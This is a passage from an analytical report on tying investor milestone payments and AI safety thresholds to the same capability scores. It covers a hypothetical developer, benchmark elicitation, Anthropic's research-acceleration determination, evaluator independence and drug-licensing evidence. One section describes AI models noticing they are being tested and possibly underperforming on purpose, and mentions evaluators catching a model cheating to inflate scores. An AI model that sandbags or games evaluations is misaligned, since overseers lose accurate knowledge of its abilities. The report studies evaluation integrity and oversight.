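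That remedy could backfire when the contract and the safety policy share a trigger. Suppose Calder's investor holds convertible debt, and the founders expect conversion at a score of 80 to cost them $4 billion. The payment is then worth only $1 billion to them, which is less than the cost of the safeguards, so they would report a true score of 82 as just under 80. Convertible debt is meant to stop founders from overstating what their product can do, but here it gives them another reason to understate it. Investors' lawyers have little reason to notice this problem, because hardly anyone in ordinary venture finance gains by understating a product.

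It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from staging itself. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) finds that two rounds of short-term finance can lead to more or less total manipulation than a single long-term arrangement. Manipulation in one round can either encourage or replace manipulation in the other. The model also suggests that regulators' efforts to prevent fraud are more effective in the first round. If that carries over to AI, an outside check on Calder's first milestone would be more useful than one on its last.

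### Whether a payment can buy honesty

A defender of shared triggers could argue that they make developers admit to dangerous abilities. Without any payment, reporting an 80 costs Calder $1.5 billion, so it would hide up to 3.9 points of ability. A $1 billion payment on the same test cuts that to 2.2 points, and a $1.5 billion payment removes the incentive to hide ability. This is a real advantage, and a reviewer who simply deletes the payment may restore that incentive.

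The argument holds only if the same score determines both whether the payment is due and whether the safeguards apply, the payment is worth more to Calder than avoiding the safeguards, and reporting the score brings the safeguards into force. If the investor accepts a private letter saying that the model reached 80, and the safety reviewer never sees it, the payment gives Calder no reason to be candid with the reviewer.

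Even when those conditions hold, the argument justifies a payment of about $1.5 billion, in effect a refund of the cost of the safeguards. The other $3.5 billion doesn't make Calder any more willing to admit to an 80, and it rewards exaggeration and haste. Häfner and Taylor (2018), in *Contracting for Research*, found a similar side effect in a model of commissioned research, where the rewards that persuade someone to do the research also tempt them to exaggerate the significance of their findings.

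A payment at 80 also doesn't encourage an honest warning at 76, when a safety team would most want one. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) study how a principal can get early warnings from an agent who can see that a project may fail. They show that she can get an honest report at no extra cost only if she then does nothing that affects the outcome. If she intervenes, the result depends less on the agent's earlier work, so a reward for results motivates that work less.

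Calder's warning would be about a model becoming too capable, but the difficulty is similar. The warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, perhaps by slowing the training, which would put the $5 billion at risk. Calder's engineers will know this when they decide whether to mention the 76. An investor would see the weaker motivation that follows an intervention as a drawback, but a safety reviewer who wants Calder to approach 80 slowly might welcome it.

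Suppose, finally, that Calder measures and reports every score honestly. The payment still makes reaching 80 by the deadline worth $5 billion more. If Calder trains the model by 20 December but its safeguards won't be ready until February, it can truthfully report the 80 the same day and still spend at least six weeks with a dangerous model that it can't properly protect.

The incentive to be candid matters more when Calder could easily hide the model's ability. If its own staff run the only test, a shared trigger may prevent a serious deception, which could justify some extra haste. If outside testers have full access to the model and report directly to the safety reviewer, Calder has little chance of hiding a score of 82, and the payment mostly encourages it to move faster.

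## Measuring whether the threshold has been reached

Calder's score of 80 depends on several choices. Someone picks a test and a version of the model, decides how much effort to put into getting good answers, marks those answers, allows for error and signs the result. Any of these choices can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### Choosing the test and the model

Calder would like the payment to depend on a test of things its models already do well, with practice questions its engineers can train on. It would prefer a safety test that requires more capability than a model needs to be dangerous, so that it can avoid the safeguards. If the safety test requires a model to run a whole weapons programme unaided, a model that can only talk a novice through the hardest steps will fail it, even though that model is dangerous.

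A test that looks hard when a contract is signed can become easy before the contract ends. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1%. An investor who wanted a distant milestone might have chosen a score of 85%, but a model scored 100% that November.

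A test is saturated once models score close to the maximum. A model that saturates the investor's test has passed it, so the payment falls due. Saturation is a bigger problem for a safety test, because the company can no longer cite a failed test as evidence that a model is safe and must rely on surveys, forecasts and argument. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

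Calder will also have several versions of its model. To get the payment, it would submit the strongest one, which perhaps only its staff can use. To avoid the safeguards, it could submit an early snapshot or the public version, which refuses dangerous requests. A weapons test counts a refusal as a failure to do the task, even though the knowledge is still in the model's weights and a thief might be able to train the refusals away.

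Estimates of Anthropic's progress depend on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on AI research speed, compares two estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving. The earlier estimate was about 1.7 times the old pace, and adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9 times.

### Thirty points on ARC-AGI-3

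Elicitation can matter even more than the choice of version. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). If a contract paid at 85%, OpenAI would collect on the first result but not the second, and it could avoid a safety duty with the same threshold by reporting only the second.

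Neither score is false, and ARC Prize verified the 100%. The calculation for Calder assumed that moving a score by 30 points would require forging results and getting many accomplices to keep quiet, which put the cost at $90 billion. Here, a different test set-up produced a large shift without any forgery. The assumption that large shifts are expensive therefore holds only if the contract fixes the test conditions.

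Investors might reasonably want either figure. If customers will use the model with the adapted software, the 100% score is closer to what those customers are buying. If the investor wants to compare developers, the standard set-up is fairer, and it also changes the ranking. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, so a clause set at 75% on that set-up would have paid Anthropic and not OpenAI.

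A safety duty should usually be based on the higher score. A customer or thief with enough skill could build software like OpenAI's, and the model would then score 100% with safeguards designed for a model that scores 70%.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that someone is testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A model that suspects a test could behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do worse, though the figure doesn't show that this model hid any ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limit of its analysis the possibility that this awareness is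 more common than the company believes.

If a model performs below its true ability, the developer loses its payment on the investor's test, and a danger can go unnoticed on the safety test. Calder therefore has a strong reason to look for hidden ability before the investor's test and much less reason before the safety test. A reviewer can ask whether Calder searched equally hard before each.

Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model's test results are misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how its staff used AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote during tests. They concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and they often caught it cheating in ways that would have inflated its scores. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. These checks depend on the company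 answering honestly and the model writing down what it is doing.

### Marking and the margin for error

Suppose Calder's model succeeds on 60% of its attempts at any task, and each attempt is independent. Its score depends on how many attempts the testers allow:

- With one attempt at each task, it scores 60.
- If one success in three attempts is enough, it scores 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.
- If all three attempts must succeed, it scores 0.6³, or about 22%.

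Calder would like the second rule for the investor and the third for the safety reviewer. The choice of rule should depend on the task. A hacker who can see whether an attack worked needs only one success, so the second rule suits a cyber threshold. A bank that wants a model to process loans needs it to succeed nearly every time.

Staff opinion is weaker evidence than scores on tasks. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed employees about their use of its models. METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

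Even a correctly marked test has a margin of error. If Calder's test has 200 questions of similar difficulty and the model scores 80%, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 74% to 86%. The contract might require Calder to be 95% sure that the model's true ability is at least 80%, which would take a score of about 85%. The safety framework might require safeguards unless Calder is 95% sure that the true ability is below 80%, so they would be required from a score of about 75%. The safeguards can therefore apply at a score about ten points lower than the payment does, even though both depend on the same test and threshold.

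For the payment, Calder would prefer to use the score without the margin and to repeat the test. A model whose true ability is 78 has about a one in four chance of scoring 80 on any sitting with fresh questions, and about a three in four chance of doing so at least once in five sittings. A reviewer should therefore ask how many times Calder ran the test as well as what the model scored. For the safety duty, Calder gains by reporting the lowest of the five scores, or their average when reporting the highest would be more cautious.

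### How Anthropic declared its research threshold met

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is probably the best-documented example of the last step, the sign-off. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and as expecting Anthropic to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration from AI improving AI as a reason for more caution. No public contract pays Anthropic for crossing the threshold, since Google's milestone depends on revenue and Amazon's on computing capacity. But shareholders and safety staff both have reason to watch the same rate of progress.

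Anthropic defines the doubling in its policy as two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the combined effect of more computing power and better methods by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that only hired more researchers would not meet the threshold.

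In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a speed-up from AI that was considerable but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below a factor of two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, though an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible.

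METR had access to the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought that those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

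METR suggested that describing 1.97 as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", although the latter is accurate. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little for safety, because nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, but it could determine who gets several billion dollars under a contract that pays at exactly 2.

METR published a longer study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have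 been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The published figures come largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

| Way of estimating the new pace | Multiple of the earlier pace | Would a clause set at 2 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 | Not on the central figure |
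| Anthropic's models, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the assumption |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 | Too close to call |

METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so a company and its investor could each choose a reasonable method and reach opposite answers about whether the threshold has been reached. The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. METR estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

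Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

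Anthropic revised its prospectus over the same weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

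This was consistent with the policy, which applies when the company can "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic also noted in the prospectus that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. Zinner explains that by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind them has already happened, so a safety decision based on those scores will come late.

A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so an investor or regulator who did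 not read the amended prospectus could have missed the determination.

Some observers thought the threshold had been crossed already. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued this from the public evidence. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and was giving her own view. She also explains why a doubling in progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' speed:

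1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the effective amount of work must rise by the square of that figure, to between four and nine times.
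3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If an investor had promised to pay once AI doubled researchers' productivity, these answers would have met the condition six times over while the company's overall progress was still close to the safety threshold. A contract based on overall progress instead of productivity could pay out years later.

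The case also shows why an investor shouldn't copy a safety threshold word for word. A forecast can be a sensible trigger for a safety duty, but using one to trigger a payment rewards the company for being optimistic. If Calder's investor had used Anthropic's "observe or expect" definition, the money would have been released on 10 November, based on forecasts the investor might never have seen. Forecasts can also differ widely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

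Recognising the threshold only after crossing it would also delay the safeguards, because the logging and monitoring that Anthropic plans past this threshold take time to build. In November, Anthropic was still evaluating what the determination implied.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposed a simpler test based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only for developers that can show adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the yardstick for these limits, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026).

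To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so models that predict the text better have lower perplexity. If a model gave the next two words probabilities of ½ and ⅛, the geometric mean is ¼ and the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

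The measure requires no human marking, and it avoids most of the choices about software and number of attempts that changed Astra's score by 30 points. Results on it also improve gradually, so a developer could see that a model was approaching a limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

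Kaplan's objections are strong, particularly when money and safety both depend on the number. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep making its model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could also train on text resembling the test passages to earn a payment for low perplexity, or leave such text out to stay on the safe side of a limit. Perplexity might still be useful as one signal among several, but if a contract used it alone, the parties would argue about which text to predict instead of arguing about software.

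### Who should run the test

Calder's own staff know the model best and can start testing it first, but they may also own shares in the company. Suppose Calder is worth $50 billion and a safety tester holds $2 million of its stock. If the whole $5 billion payment were gain, it would raise the value of that stock by about $200,000, and the cost of the safeguards would reduce it by $60,000. The tester would gain $140,000 if a shared test came out at 80. With separate tests, the tester, like Calder, gains by finding that the investor's milestone has been met and the safety threshold has not.

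Calder could pay its testers in cash rather than shares, which make them less likely to give a warning. Two objections have some force: a warning is more convincing when the person giving it loses a lot of money by doing so, and colleagues may be readier to listen to testers who are paid like everyone else. But both are about how people receive a warning once someone has given it. Cash pay would also be affordable if it covered only the few people who run the decisive tests and sign the result.

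The people who sign are often founders with large stakes in the company. At Anthropic, the two decision-makers are the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, both co-founders. This is a general weakness of the arrangement, not evidence of why Anthropic made its determination in November. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could confirm such decisions. The trust can elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested.

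Outside evaluators may hold no shares in the company, but they may depend on it in other ways. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that a team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives even an unpaid evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

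The terms of access affect how much weight an outside opinion deserves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. In the longer assessment, METR saw far more and controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

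When a payment depends on the score, a reviewer should find out whether the evaluator can run the test or only read the company's results, and whether the company can stop the evaluator from publishing. The evaluator's fee should be the same whatever the score. It would be better still if Calder and its investor split the fee, though both may want a score of 80 and neither represents the public.

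Evaluators also need employees who can speak to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts.

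The published accounts don't establish who is right, but they show what can go wrong when a company and its staff disagree about what an evaluator may know. An employee who told the evaluator an inconvenient fact would run an even greater risk if $5 billion depended on the result. A company could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing, before the test, who may talk to the evaluator and about what.

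Rival developers have the skill to test each other's models and no reason to rate them too favorably. According to a second-hand account in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), the two companies reached the contract stage of an agreement to do this, then abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan describes two problems that could make such agreements unstable. A tester can use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, and if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning could be used against the company in court.

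A shared trigger would give rivals another reason to mislead. A score of 80 is worth a net $3.5 billion to Calder, so a competitor that wanted to hurt it would report a lower one. That would deprive the public of the safeguards as well as Calder of the payment. Rivals are more useful for finding specific dangers, which Calder can reproduce and check, than for deciding whether a score passes a threshold.

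A government tester holds no stock and doesn't need Calder's business. The UK AI Security Institute already tests some models before release. But it may depend on developers for early access unless a law requires them to provide it, and a government may hesitate to slow a company it considers a national asset. A public institute is unlikely to run a test for a private investor or to finish by 31 December, so it is better suited to judging the safety threshold, and an independent firm can judge the milestone. The two should see each other's results, because Calder could otherwise show each of them a different version of the model.

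## How milestone payments have affected drug development

Drug companies have for decades made payments to one another that depend on test results, and economists have studied how companies behave when money depends on those results. Most of the studies examine incentives similar to milestone payments, such as a manager's bonus or a small company's wish to survive. A few compare licensed drugs, which usually carry milestone payments, with drugs a company invented itself.

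### A typical licence

A small biotech company that discovers a promising compound rarely has the money to test it on thousands of patients, so it may license the right to develop and sell the drug to a larger company. The larger company makes an upfront payment at signing and pays more each time the drug reaches an agreed stage, such as the start of a new trial phase or approval by a regulator. It also pays a royalty, a percentage of sales, once the drug is on the market.

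Phase 1 trials check a drug's safety in a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for the right dose and for signs that the drug works in patients. Phase 3 trials can involve thousands of patients. The regulator, which in America is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the evidence. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites an analysis of 9,704 projects from 2011 to 2020 in which 52% of drugs passed Phase 1, 29% passed Phase 2, 58% passed Phase 3 and 91% passed the review. At those rates, about 8% of the drugs that entered Phase 1 would get through all four stages.

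With odds like these, buyers pay little at the start. In the law firm Goodwin's database of more than 200 licences and collaborations (2026), the median early-stage deal of 2025 was worth $470 million on paper. Upfront payments made up 3.7% of the value of early-stage deals, up from 1.5%. Morgan Lewis' *M&A Considerations Across the Evolving Life Sciences Sector* (2026) reports that buyers pay more at signing for drugs closer to approval, and leave less to later payments.

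Suppose a licence has a headline value of $470 million, of which $17 million is due at signing, $140 million depends on the trials and approval, and the rest depends on sales. At average success rates, the $140 million is worth less than $18 million on the day of signing, even before allowing for years of waiting:

| Event | Payment | Chance of reaching it | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 begins | $10 million | 52% | $5.2 million |
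| Phase 3 begins | $30 million | 15% | $4.5 million |
| Approval | $100 million | 8% | $8.0 million |

Calder both trains the model and collects the money. Under this licence, as under most, the larger company runs the trials, decides whether to continue, and owes money if it does. The $30 million due at the start of Phase 3 gives the larger company a reason to drop or delay a doubtful drug. The small company wants the drug to advance but no longer controls it. It relies on an efforts clause, which sets how hard the larger company must try, and can sue if it thinks the larger company did too little.

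### How much of the money arrives

The best payout figures come from SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents companies' former shareholders after a takeover. Its *2025 Life Sciences M&A Earnout Achievement* (Wallen, 2025) covers 466 purchases of private life-sciences companies. Of these, 342 included an earnout, and 242 had at least one milestone due by mid-2025.

Among the drug companies in the sample, 609 milestones had come due across 128 deals. According to Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* (2025), the companies met 136 of them, or 22%, and their former owners received $6.5 billion. The companies missed 443, worth $27.4 billion, and the other 30 were pending. The former owners had received none of the milestone money in 45% of the deals, and at least three quarters of it in only 5%. The share of milestones met was 34% in 2021.

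Published payout rates vary with what the analyst counts. BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* calculates that buyers had paid 19% of the $34.8 billion due on drug deals. The 9.5% in the headline also covers medical devices and diagnostics, and apparently includes milestones that are not yet due. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* puts the payout rate at about one dollar in five across all deals with an earnout.

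These figures describe takeovers. Goodwin's database records what the parties to a licence promise to pay, not what they later pay. The invented licence above would pay out about 13% of its trial and approval milestones on average, so the true rate for licences may also be low. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that buyers behave badly, because most drugs fail even when everyone tries hard. But the totals don't separate drugs that failed from drugs that a buyer gave up on too early.

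An investor who priced an AI capability milestone like a drug milestone would probably have to pay far more often than expected, and the developer would have more control over when. Calder can often raise a model's score by training it for longer, whereas more money and effort can't turn an ineffective compound into a medicine. Even the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark lasted only eight months.

### Small companies and weak candidates

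*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by listed companies. Established companies sponsored 139, and young companies with less than $30 million in revenue sponsored the other 96. The young companies typically had no product on the market and only one or two drugs in development.

| | Established companies | Young companies | Young companies with large cash reserves |
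|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved to Phase 2 within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients in Phase 2 whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase 2 drugs that moved to Phase 3 within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The young companies started Phase 2 sooner than the established ones but had much less success after that. Among the drugs that reached Phase 2 within two years, the FDA eventually approved 28.6% of those from established companies and 8.5% of those from young ones.

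Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this to what managers lose when a trial stops. Suppose a Phase 2 trial costs $25 million, the drug will be worth $200 million if the trial succeeds, and the company could sell the compound today for $5 million. Shareholders should want the trial if its chance of success is at least 15%. Managers who also value keeping their jobs and their research programme at $10 million will go ahead with a chance as low as 10%. An established company has other drugs to work on, so its senior managers lose little by dropping one.

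Young companies might also rationally accept worse odds if they were working on more original drugs or aiming at bigger markets, but controlling for both made almost no difference to the result. Their successful drugs also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in the first year against $99.7 million for established companies, although young companies had only seven launches and presumably smaller sales forces. The tumour results are less certain than they appear in the table. In the 108 Phase 2 trials that began within two years and had published results, the unadjusted gap was 4.4 percentage points, which could have been chance, though it grew to 5.9 points after adjustment for other differences.

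The study examines the wish to keep a company alive, which is only similar to the incentive from a milestone payment. Its closest evidence on milestones comes from alliances, in which larger partners helped pay for young companies' drugs in return for rights to sell them. Alliances covered 62.5% of the young companies' drugs, and these drugs were about as likely to enter Phase 2 as the rest, so a partner's money didn't visibly make young companies more reckless or more careful. But an alliance combines trial funding, sales rights and several kinds of obligation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of milestones.

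Young companies that were short of cash were only slightly more likely than established ones to start Phase 2, probably because they had to persuade somebody to pay for it. This supports staging investments, but only if the investor looks at the evidence before paying. A contract that pays automatically when Phase 2 begins, or at a score of 80, removes that check.

### Licensed drugs compared with a company's own

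Guedj's 2005 doctoral thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, examined 4,057 drug candidates that 40 large companies sponsored between 1984 and 2001. Smaller companies had discovered 447 of them, which the large companies developed under contract. Because each large company could have drugs of both kinds, Guedj could compare how the same company treated them.

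The companies continued the contract drugs more often than their own, and the contract drugs were less likely to succeed. Guedj attributes this to the rigidity of contracts. A company can cancel its own project when circumstances change, but a partner may have a right to have the work continue.

This evidence is about whole contracts. Milestone payments alone would normally give a company a reason to stop, since one that owes $30 million for moving a drug into Phase 3 can avoid the payment by ending development. Yet these companies stopped less often. Other terms, perhaps the efforts clauses, seem to have outweighed the payments. In an AI contract, too, a duty to keep working towards a milestone can matter as much as the money attached to it. A developer that wanted to pause for safety might already have promised its investor that it would keep working.

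Danzon, Nicholson and a colleague found the opposite. Drugs developed in an alliance tended to succeed more often in Phases 2 and 3, particularly when the licensee was a large company. *A Breath of Fresh Air* (2009) described the evidence as mixed. Da Rin and colleagues have since studied 3,802 projects from 2006 to 2020 at 42 of the 50 largest drug companies. They found that 13.6% of licensed drugs succeeded from Phase 1 to approval, compared with 5.3% of the companies' own drugs.

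Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as success. Da Rin and colleagues count a trial phase as a success if the drug moves on to the next one. A contract that makes a drug hard to cancel will raise this success rate without improving the drug. They found signs of this among 377 abandoned projects whose reasons were known, where a change in business priorities was more often the reason for dropping in-house drugs than licensed ones. But when they left such cases out, licensed drugs still did better. At the time of the deal, independent analysts had also rated licensed drugs as more likely to win approval than similar in-house drugs, so the large companies seem to have chosen well. None of these studies compares licences with large milestones to licences with small ones, the comparison an investor would most like to see.

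### Bonuses for moving a drug forward

The clearest evidence that paying for progress lowers quality comes from executive pay. Da Rin and colleagues read the annual reports of the 42 companies in their study to find which ones tied executives' bonuses to research goals, such as the number of drugs that entered a new phase. The share that did rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. These goals determined about a quarter of variable pay at the companies that used them. At Amgen in 2020, they determined 30% of the annual bonus, including 10% for advancing early-stage drugs.

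Companies with these bonuses had a lower Phase 2 success rate for their own drugs, relative to the drugs they had licensed. Most of the effect came from annual bonuses, and little from long-term share awards. In Phases 1 and 3, the bonuses made no difference or seemed to help.

Da Rin and colleagues think Phase 2 is different because the research team knows things that senior managers don't. Before Phase 1, managers have a standard set of laboratory and animal results. Before Phase 3, they have a large file of patient data, and they examine the drug closely because the trial ahead may cost $310 million. Before Phase 2, the evidence is thin and most drugs fail anyway, so nobody gets into much trouble for advancing a poor one. If the same holds in AI, a milestone does the most harm where the developer's staff understand a model much better than the investor or the board does.

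Companies with poor results might have introduced bonuses to improve them, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Da Rin and colleagues followed companies for up to seven years before and after the change. The gap between licensed and in-house drugs showed no clear trend beforehand and widened afterwards, while the success rate of licensed drugs stayed about the same. Companies also had more in-house projects, about one more after four years and two more after nine, compared with a median of six. The timing makes reverse causation less likely, though companies that adopted bonuses may have changed other things in the same years.

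This study tests pay inside a company, but it also suggests that milestone payments may explain why licensed drugs escaped the problem. A company that must pay its partner to advance a drug has a reason to examine the drug first. The idea is plausible, but the study doesn't test it separately. If it is right, a milestone payment can make the recipient careless and the payer careful, so the result depends on which of them decides, which in Calder's case is the recipient.

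AstraZeneca's scientists came to a similar view when they reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010. They found that 5 of the 28 drugs that failed in Phase 2 for lack of effect had entered it on weak evidence. They said one reason might be that the company set yearly targets for the number of drugs advanced, though five drugs is a small number. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, made the general point that "If you reward progression, you will get progression." Pfizer's researchers found that many of their Phase 2 programmes had started without good evidence that the drug acted on its target in the body, so when such a trial failed, the team couldn't tell whether the drug or the theory behind it was wrong.

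From 2011 AstraZeneca judged projects by five questions, including whether it had the right biological target and the right patients, and encouraged what it called truth-seeking. The share of its drug candidates that got from selection to the end of Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This rise cannot all be credited to the end of counting. *Six decades of evidence*, an article about why drugs fail, notes that AstraZeneca also changed how it validated biological targets, chose patients and assessed safety. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the figures cover well-established biological targets and conventional kinds of drug, which are an easier test than new biology. The case also concerns internal company goals and has no comparison group.

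Eli Lilly tried a different structure with Chorus, a small unit that runs early trials separately from the company's main development staff. Its task is to find out quickly and cheaply whether a drug works, so clearly showing that a drug fails counts as success. Lilly's staff reported in 2015 that Chorus had saved substantial time and money over ten years. However, they were assessing their own company, and the savings could be due as much to the small team and outside contractors as to the change in what counted as success. Still, Chorus is the closest the industry has to a team whose reward doesn't depend on the result, and Calder needs the same independence in its safety testers.

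### Whether companies distort trial results

Drug trials have a threshold like Calder's 80. Regulators and doctors usually want a result to be statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing. A sponsor whose result falls just short has a strong reason to improve it slightly. If many sponsors did so, unusually many results would land just past the threshold.

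In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for a spike in results just past the threshold for statistical significance. They collected 12,621 results on the main outcomes of 4,977 Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register of trials, and found no such spike. Similar studies of academic journals in fields including economics and the life sciences have found one.

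Phase 3 trials by smaller drug companies did show a different irregularity. The number of results jumped at the threshold and stayed high beyond it, which suggests that some companies had kept failures out of the register. The jump didn't appear in secondary outcomes, where less money is at stake.

Companies also reported significant results far more often in Phase 3 than in Phase 2 (70.6% against 45.7%). For universities and government sponsors, both figures were about 35%. Some increase is natural and even desirable, because companies should drop drugs that do badly in Phase 2. To see how much of the increase this selection explained, Adda and colleagues matched Phase 2 trials with later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how likely each Phase 2 result was to lead to a Phase 3 trial, then calculated what share of Phase 3 results would be expected to be significant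 from this selection alone.

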